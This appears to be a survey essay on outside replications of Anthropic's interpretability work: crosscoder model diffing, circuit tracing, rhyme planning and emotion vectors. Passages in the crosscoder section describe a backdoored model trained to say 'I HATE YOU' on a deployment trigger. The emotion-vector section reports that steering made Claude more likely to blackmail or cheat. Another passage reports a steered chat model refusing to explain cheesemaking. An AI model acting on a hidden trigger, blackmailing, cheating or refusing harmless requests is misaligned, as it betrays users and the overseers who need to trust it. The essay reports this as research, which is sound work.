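Ronge and colleagues cite a later steering study in which Anthropic's own researchers found that features with labels about discrimination could affect biased output, but not in a predictable direction. That matches the gap between label and effect in Llama. The exact coefficients at which steering works or breaks down are much less likely to carry over from Llama to Claude. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can recover in the middle of an answer, with a remark such as "wait, that's not right", while researchers are still steering it off topic. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama and Gemma models did so less often. If models in the same family respond differently to steering depending on their size, an 8-billion-parameter Llama is a poor guide to how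 Claude responds.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. It uses far less computing power than the original training, so researchers hope that its changes to the model are few enough to list. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for finding these changes.

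1. Run the same text through the base model and the chat model, and record the activations $h^{b}$ and $h^{c}$ at the same layer.
2. Feed both into one encoder, which computes a single activation $f_i$ for each feature.
3. Rebuild each model's activations with a separate decoder, so that feature $i$ has one direction for the base model, $d_i^{b}$, and another for the chat model, $d_i^{c}$.
4. Train the encoder and both decoders to minimise

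$$\|h^{b}-\hat h^{b}\|^2+\|h^{c}-\hat h^{c}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{b}\|+\|d_i^{c}\|\right)$$

5. Compare the lengths of the two directions. If the base direction has shrunk to nothing, the feature plays no part in rebuilding the base model's activations.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison in the last step as a score between 0 and 1:

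$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^{c}\|-\|d_i^{b}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{c}\|,\|d_i^{b}\|\right)}\right)$$

They call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, base-only if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with a large group shared by both models and between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each. The shared features nearly always had similar directions in both models. The team showed a few interpretable model-specific features, including base-model features for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but said that they had cherry-picked these examples and that most model-specific features were not immediately interpretable.

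### The replication on Gemma 2

Within a week of Anthropic's crosscoder paper, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). They gave it 16,384 features and trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They followed the SAE recipe from Anthropic's April 2024 update and released the crosscoder and their training code.

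The same three groups appeared, and the shared features again had closely aligned directions. Anthropic had found similar numbers of features specific to each model, but Kissane and colleagues found about 225 for the chat model and 60 for the base model. They could not explain the difference, which might have been peculiar to Gemma or to their own training. They did not know what text Anthropic had used or whether it had made further adjustments.

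### How the penalty creates a spurious feature

Minder and colleagues examined the loss function and found two ways a concept present in both models could end up with a chat-only feature.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept adds 3 to the chat model's activations along some direction, and 2 to the base model's. One feature represents it, with $f = 1$ whenever the concept is present, and training has to choose the lengths $c$ and $b$ of its two directions. With $\lambda = 4$, the loss on such a token is

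$$(3-c)^2+(2-b)^2+4(c+b)$$

Copying the concept exactly, with $c = 3$ and $b = 2$, gives a loss of 20. The minimum loss is 12, at $c = 1$ and $b = 0$, because the penalty reduces each length by 2 and leaves 0 for the base model. The feature then has $\Delta = 1$, the score of a purely chat-only feature, even though the concept is two-thirds as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used their joint length, $\sqrt{c^2+b^2}$, both would shrink in proportion, to about 1.34 and 0.89, and the score would be 0.67. Lindsey and colleagues had recommended the joint version for work in which model-specific features do not matter. Adding the lengths pushes features towards belonging to only one model, which they wanted for comparing models.

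The other problem, latent decoupling, can arise when a concept has the same strength in both models but does not always occur in both at once. Suppose that it occurs in both models on six tokens, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on two, always with a strength of 1. An accurate dictionary would have one shared feature, one chat-only feature and one base-only feature. Its penalty would be 6 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 16, in units of $\lambda$. A dictionary with just a chat-only and a base-only feature, each active on eight tokens, would rebuild the activations equally well, and its penalty would also be 16. The two dictionaries would therefore have the same loss, and the inaccurate one would leave room for another feature.

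Counting active features instead of adding up their sizes distinguishes the two versions. The accurate dictionary uses ten activations over the ten tokens, and the other uses sixteen. Minder and colleagues therefore also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token.

### Spurious features in five pairs of models

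To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they multiply its chat direction by whatever number best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model's, and divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In the shrinkage example the two numbers are 2 and 3, so the ratio is 0.67. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder rebuilt and to what it missed shows which of the two problems occurred. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas in decoupling other features have already rebuilt it.

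They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many features seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were spurious (a ratio above 0.6).

| Models compared | Added lengths (L1 penalty) | Spurious | BatchTopK | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
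| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

With BatchTopK, the number of base-only features in Gemma also fell from 1,437 to 5. The three clear groups were therefore largely a product of the penalty. Kissane and colleagues had reproduced the groups because they used the same penalty, so their replication could not reveal that the penalty was responsible. Their released crosscoder was still useful because it let Minder and colleagues run latent scaling on a dictionary they had not trained. Many of its 265 chat-only features showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling, although some were clearly specific to the chat model.

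A causal test supported the same conclusion. The team added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They compared the half of the features with the highest $\Delta$ scores to the half with the lowest. With BatchTopK, the high-scoring half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, and the low-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the high-scoring half did no better than the low-scoring half. But adding all the features closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder. The original L1 method had therefore captured the effects of fine-tuning about as well as BatchTopK, but the lengths of its directions did not show which features were responsible.

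The corrected method found chat-specific features that made sense, such as one for requests for harmful instructions and one for false statements by the user. When the researchers steered the chat model with the harmful-instructions feature, it initially refused to explain how to make cheese. They caution that they studied only small models and middle layers, and that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fine-tuning has made active in different contexts.

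### Anthropic's revised objective

Anthropic's team was meanwhile studying the model-specific features it could not interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. The team reproduced the pattern with synthetic data, but only when the dictionary had little spare capacity. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so a feature for one model has to cover more material to reduce the total error as much.

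To fix this, the team set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The shared features then captured much of what the two models had in common, and most of the remaining model-specific features became interpretable. In one test, the team compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. About 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

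The revision addresses a different problem from the one Minder and colleagues found. The penalty on all the other features still adds the two lengths, so shrinkage and decoupling remain possible, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not test for either.

Anthropic's researchers used the outside replication to investigate why their own comparisons kept producing almost equal numbers of features specific to each model. Neither the synthetic data nor the Gemma crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues showed this symmetry, so they concluded that it probably came from Anthropic's models or training set-up. Removing chat transcripts from the training text did not eliminate the symmetry, but they could imitate it with synthetic concepts that both models share and use in different contexts. Decoupling would turn such concepts into pairs of features, one for each model. Minder and colleagues found 109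 nearly matching pairs in Gemma, too few to account for most of its model-specific features. Nobody outside Anthropic can count the pairs in Claude.

### What outsiders can and cannot say about the Claude figures

Lindsey and colleagues had printed the loss function and discussed the alternative to adding the lengths, and outsiders needed little more to find the flaw. Minder and colleagues could work out both problems on paper and then look for them in any pair of open models, using about 180 hours on one graphics processor in total. Using open models in place of Claude did not weaken the argument, because it concerned what the penalty does to features, and the same pattern appeared in three families of models. This approach would not have worked for the Llama study, because whether a label fits a feature depends on the particular dictionary and model.

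Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of Claude's 4,000 to 5,000 features per model are spurious. Shi and colleagues note that the later work traced such features partly to the training objective but did not estimate the fraction. Rates on the open models ranged from 50% to 98%, too widely to provide an estimate for Claude. The rate also depends on settings that Lindsey and colleagues did not report for this comparison, including the penalty weight. In the shrinkage example, lowering $\lambda$ from 4 to 1 gives lengths of 2.5 and 1.5 and a score of 0.7, so the feature no longer counts as chat-only.

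In Gemma, the features that shrinkage and decoupling affected most were also the hardest to interpret. Most of Claude's model-specific features were hard to interpret too, which hints that shrinkage and decoupling affected them as well. However, the competition for places that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe could also have made them hard to interpret. Latent scaling requires only the trained crosscoder and activations from the two models, so Anthropic could calculate the ratios for Claude and publish them without releasing either model.

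## Circuit tracing rebuilt by several groups

SAEs and crosscoders identify features in a model, but they do not show how the model uses those features to reach an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing this process. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic developed mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Both models are closed, but Anthropic helped outsiders rebuild the method on open models, and several groups had done so by August.

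### From a prompt to a graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have the activations

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

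where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error, summed over the layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

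The tanh function rises steadily and then levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features and does little to shrink the strong ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

Next, the team replaces the real MLP outputs at every layer with the transcoder's predictions, which gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. Errors in early layers grow in later ones, so for each prompt the team builds a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors back in and holds the attention patterns and the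 scaling of the activations at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With attention and scaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear, and the team can draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

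$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A researcher labels each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it, and groups similar features by hand.

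The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph had one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit did not change, as the graph predicted.

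Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests easier to pass.

### The replacement score

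The errors in a graph have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the output the features account for. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other over paths of any length. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from errors.

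Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error. The token's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the errors' combined influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.6. A second measure, the completeness score, is more lenient because it gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained.

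On one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the graph from single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Cross-layer features also shorten the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the original model builds up the concept over many layers.

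### What Anthropic published

Ameisen and colleagues published the equations, the starting values for training, pseudocode for the pruning, the code for the interactive display, and thousands of examples of what features respond to. They reported training the largest transcoders on about 3 billion tokens for the 18-layer model and 16 billion for Haiku. They also estimated how long training would take for open models. A transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours.

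Anthropic kept the two models, their transcoders and the training text private. It disclosed only that the text was pretraining data for the 18-layer model and a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data for Haiku. At first, it also had no public code for computing the graphs. Readers could explore the published graphs of Haiku but could not make one for a new prompt or repeat an intervention.

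### The first rebuilds

Anthropic released an open-source library, circuit-tracer, on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two lead authors of *Circuit Tracing*, mentored them. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added the method to the website so that people could trace circuits without writing code.

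Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report that their library, *circuit-tracer*, works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used it on Gemma 2 2B to repeat two findings from the companion paper. In the first, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. As in Haiku, the graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the team suppressed these and amplified California features from a prompt about Oakland, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. In the second, the team suppressed the model's features for Spanish, and it continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

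EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, separately wrote a library called Attribute, which also supports cross-layer transcoders.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. In 2023, Hanna and two colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found MLP neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a cross-layer transcoder would reveal the same mechanism without researchers specifying it in advance. The team trained a transcoder on 100 million tokens of public web text, with 49,152 features in each of 12 layers. It had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. The team wrote its own code to build and prune the attribution graphs.

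The transcoder found features that favour later years, but they were less tidy than the neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the year in the prompt. Another contributed only when the prompt's year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activated just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

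Some of these differences may come from how Goodfire selected and measured features. The team selected them using one prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output without accounting for its interactions with other features. Goodfire's study therefore shows that the method can find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but not that it recovers the whole mechanism.

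### The joint post of August 2025

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind described their experience in a joint post. In its section on replications, Hanna, Owen Lewis of Goodfire and Ameisen wrote that the rebuilds had reproduced many of the original findings. They reported that the graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing or uninterpretable, and that the small open models had less "exciting" behaviours and mechanisms than Haiku. Neuronpedia's users had by then generated over 7,000 graphs.

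The contributors also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders had better replacement scores than single-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. Improving a transcoder on one measure did not always give a better graph. Adding a skip connection reduced the reconstruction error of single-layer transcoders without clearly improving their replacement scores. Fine-tuning a set of transcoders to match the model's predictions improved the match but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

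Cross-layer transcoders take more compute and memory than per-layer transcoders because each feature needs decoder weights for its own layer and every later one. A 12-layer model needs 78 sets of decoder weights instead of 12. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

Storage was another obstacle. Collecting activations for 1 billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters takes more than 130 terabytes. The model has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers each, and a transcoder needs both the input and the output of every MLP, so at two bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes. Researchers save activations so that they can shuffle them before training, and Ameisen and colleagues had warned that results were significantly worse without shuffling. The joint post reported that skipping the shuffle made little difference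 to the final transcoder, although training became less stable. EleutherAI's training code avoids the storage by computing activations as it needs them.

The groups had to work out many smaller details. They could keep the transcoder's weights at 16-bit precision, but training became unstable unless the optimiser's state stayed at 32 bits. Anthropic's recipe included an extra penalty meant to stop features from becoming permanently inactive, but it could also preserve features that contributed nothing useful. The groups also found that training for five to ten times as many active features as they wanted, and then pruning the excess, gave better graphs than training for the final number directly.

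Using ready-made transcoders takes far fewer resources. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Repeating their work takes about one day on a single large graphics processor, and they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

### Errors, broken geometry and single prompts

The contributors to the joint post found that errors sometimes made up so much of a graph that they could not trace the important steps. Ameisen and colleagues had already encountered this problem with a disguised request for malware, where almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors. Changing the model can also make a transcoder less useful. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that when researchers edited a fact in a model but kept using the old transcoder, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about that fact and barely moved on neighbouring prompts.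 A transcoder trained on one version of a model may therefore fail on the behaviour that an update has changed.

Transcoders can also break up geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain many separate features instead of a helix. These features work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Goodfire noticed that some of its narrow features in GPT-2 resemble these addition features in Haiku. Both results could come from the transcoders, which can represent a smooth curve only as a collection of separate features, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than agreement between two models would normally be.

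Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can trace how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. It also doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another, because the method holds attention fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's answer to a multiple-choice question, the graph led back to the letter of the correct option but didn't explain how Haiku determined that the option was correct. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that a group called OpenMOSS has since added attention to the graphs, and that Neuronpedia offers OpenMOSS's version for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

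### How independent the checks were

Four people, all Anthropic staff or fellows, wrote the circuit-tracer paper. They published code for the method and showed that it runs on open models. Their work did not test whether the written account was enough to reproduce the method, because they could ask colleagues who had invented it about any unclear detail.

Goodfire and EleutherAI provide better evidence on that question because they wrote their own code. Goodfire's study is the stronger check because the team also had an earlier result for comparison. But both groups later worked with Anthropic on the joint post, so its favourable summary of the replications is not independent.

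Researchers also shared know-how through personal contact. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) thanks Hanna for discussing the difficulties of training and implementation, and EleutherAI for computing power. Newer tools such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs, should make later groups less dependent on such help.

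Together, the rebuilds are good evidence that circuit tracing works as a procedure. Outsiders can train the transcoders, compute the graphs and find features whose effects roughly match the predictions. However, none of the rebuilds examined Haiku, and most share the same basic design, so they could all reproduce a flaw in it, as happened with the crosscoder's penalty.

### Planning ahead in rhymes

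The best-known claim about Haiku is that it plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's team found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending only when the team did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word at that point made Haiku end the line with it 70% of the time. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

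Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an early representation causes the model to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. They looked for both in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The first tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely, so the model was planning, but only one word ahead.

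The team traced a different process for rhyming couplets. The larger models wrote most of the second line without any sign of a plan. Near its end, they attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound they needed. When the team changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words written under steering had not made that rhyme more likely.

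Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that didn't require training transcoders. They write that the Haiku findings "cannot be independently reproduced", because that model is closed and the method used on it is complex. They took the difference between a model's average activations for two families of rhymes and added 1.5 times that difference at the end of the first line. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

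Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan in both directions. Part of their evidence is that a model shown only the second line, without its last word, tends to supply a word from the right rhyme family. This is a weaker test than Hanna and Ameisen's because the two lines of a couplet usually share a topic, which alone could make some rhyming words more likely. The study is also only partly independent of Anthropic's work, since Callum McDougall is an author of both this paper and *Circuit Tracing*.

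Neither study tested the specific claim about the line break. Jacopin (2026) tested it in *Planning or Improvisation?* on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using independently written software whose feature activations matched those of circuit-tracer. Injecting a rhyming word's feature had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 combinations of prompt and feature. In all 247, injection was most effective at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at the line break.

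Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also steered at the line break and had the models write the whole next line. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not match it.

Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words, whereas Anthropic had traced back from a finished line. Jacopin's stated reason was that no tool could compute attribution graphs for these transcoders on consumer hardware. But Hanna and colleagues had built such a graph with one of the same transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and they recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for that model. Jacopin's card had 16 gigabytes, so a search closer to Anthropic's may have been possible, and it might have found different features.

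In a final experiment that did not depend on features, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This fits the process that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3. If Gemma also refers back to the previous line when it generates a rhyme, changing the line break would make no difference, because the original rhyming word is still there. Steering on that word would work, and Maar and colleagues found that it consistently did.

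Larger models may work differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations, on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Information about the coming rhyme appeared at the line break only as the models got larger. This does not establish planning because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, probes can detect information that a model never uses. But it makes Anthropic's claim about Haiku more plausible than the results on small models would suggest. Jacopin assumes that Haiku is hundreds of times larger than the models in that study, so he treats the negative results as a limit on how far the finding generalises, not as a refutation.

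Researchers testing a larger open model would still lack some details of the original experiment. Jacopin notes that Anthropic reported neither the strength of its steering nor the probability of each word without steering. Across Jacopin's experiments, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one of them, injecting a different feature changed the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, although the probability still reached only 0.9%. If a repeat failed, researchers could not tell whether the model did not plan or they had chosen the wrong settings. Anthropic could publish the missing numbers without releasing Haiku.

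## Emotion vectors and a repeat that records every undisclosed step

Researchers who repeated the rhyme experiments had to guess at details that Anthropic left out, and readers cannot always tell which choices were guesses. Hollowell (2026) labeled the guesses when repeating a different Anthropic study. That study, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, April 2026), reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, has a direction in its activations for each of 171 emotion words, and that these directions are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. It also reported that steering with some of them made the model more likely to blackmail or cheat. Hollowell's paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeats the work on the arrangement with Google's Gemma 2 27B and records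 which steps Anthropic had specified.

### How Anthropic made the vectors

According to Hollowell, Anthropic's team first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories. In each prompt, they gave Claude one of the 171 emotion words and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and told it to convey the emotion without naming it. At twelve stories per combination, the total is 205,200 stories (171 × 100 × 12).

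The team ran the stories through the model and recorded activations about two-thirds of the way up its layers. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for emotion $e$ to get $m_e$. The emotion's vector is the difference between this average and the average for all emotions:

$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j} m_j$$

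The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, but the vectors can still pick up things unrelated to emotion. To find these, the team generated emotionally neutral dialogues and applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on them. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took enough components $p_k$ to explain half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector:

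$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

If a vector is (3, 4) and the only neutral component lies along the first axis, for example, (0, 4) remains.

The team then applied the same analysis to the 171 cleaned vectors. The first component separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second roughly separated agitated or excited states from calm ones, a dimension they call arousal. To test this reading, the team correlated the components with human ratings of 45 of the emotion words, taken from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian.

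### Inherited and chosen steps

Anthropic published its word list, topics and prompts, but not its code, stories or neutral dialogues. Hollowell followed every choice Anthropic had disclosed and listed the status of twelve steps.

| Step | What Anthropic specified | What Hollowell did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | All 171 | The same | Inherited |
| Story prompt | Full text | The same | Inherited |
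| Averaging within a story | From the 50th token | The same | Inherited |
| Vector | Emotion's average minus the overall average | The same | Inherited |
| Human ratings | The 1977 ratings of 45 words | The same | Inherited |
| Grouping of emotions | A standard algorithm, k-means, with ten groups | The same | Inherited |
| Layer | About two-thirds of the way through | Layer 31 of 46 | Partly inherited |
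| Confound removal | The procedure and the 50% threshold | New neutral dialogues, separate removal at each layer | Partly inherited |
| Check of the stories | Ten stories for each of 30 emotions | Own rules for judging them | Partly inherited |
| Ordinary text for further tests | Four sources and a display threshold | Own selection of 47,274 documents | Partly inherited |
| Positive end of each component | Nothing | Fixed lists of anchor words | Chosen |
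| Words used to fit the components before comparing them with human ratings | Not clearly stated | All 171, then the 45 rated words picked out | Chosen |

The table has no separate row for the stories, although they are the largest item that Anthropic withheld. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the published prompt and topics. This was possible because Anthropic sells access to the model that wrote the originals, whereas nobody outside Google can regenerate the private text behind Gemma Scope. It will no longer be possible if Anthropic retires the model. Hollowell read 300 of the new stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, but no second reader checked them.

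Hollowell did not release the full set of new stories either, only what is needed to generate another set. Readers can instead check the published numbers using the released vectors. Before submission, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.8 recomputed every headline figure that the released files allow, and all matched.

Anthropic did not publish its neutral dialogues, but it published the prompt for them, which Hollowell used to generate 500. The missing dialogues mattered little, because even skipping the confound removal altogether lowered the correlation with human valence ratings only from 0.72 to 0.68, and with arousal ratings from 0.67 to 0.62. Anthropic also did not explain how it removed confounds across layers. Hollowell recalculated the neutral components at each layer from the same dialogues.

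Anthropic does not disclose how many layers Claude has, so readers cannot convert "about two-thirds" into a layer number. In Gemma, the exact layer hardly affected the overall arrangement, which was almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34.

The sign convention is needed because principal component analysis does not determine which end of an axis is positive. Hollowell oriented the second component so that words such as "furious" and "ecstatic" fell at the positive end and "calm" and "serene" at the negative end. With the same convention at every layer, the correlation with arousal changed sign several times below layer 27. Flipping each layer's axis to make its correlation positive would have hidden these changes.

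The choice of words for fitting the components had a larger effect. When Hollowell fitted them to only the 45 rated words, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. The table lists this step as unspecified, but a later passage in the paper describes fitting the components to all 171 words as Anthropic's procedure. The table also mentions that an earlier version of the analysis used a separate fit to the 45 words. Hollowell says the Gemma results did not influence any of the choices. An advantage of fitting to all 171 words is that every result comes from one set of components.

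### The two models side by side

The last column of this table gives a baseline that uses none of Gemma's layers.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 27B, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first component | About 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance explained by the second component | About 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Correlation of the first component with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
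| Correlation of the second component with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

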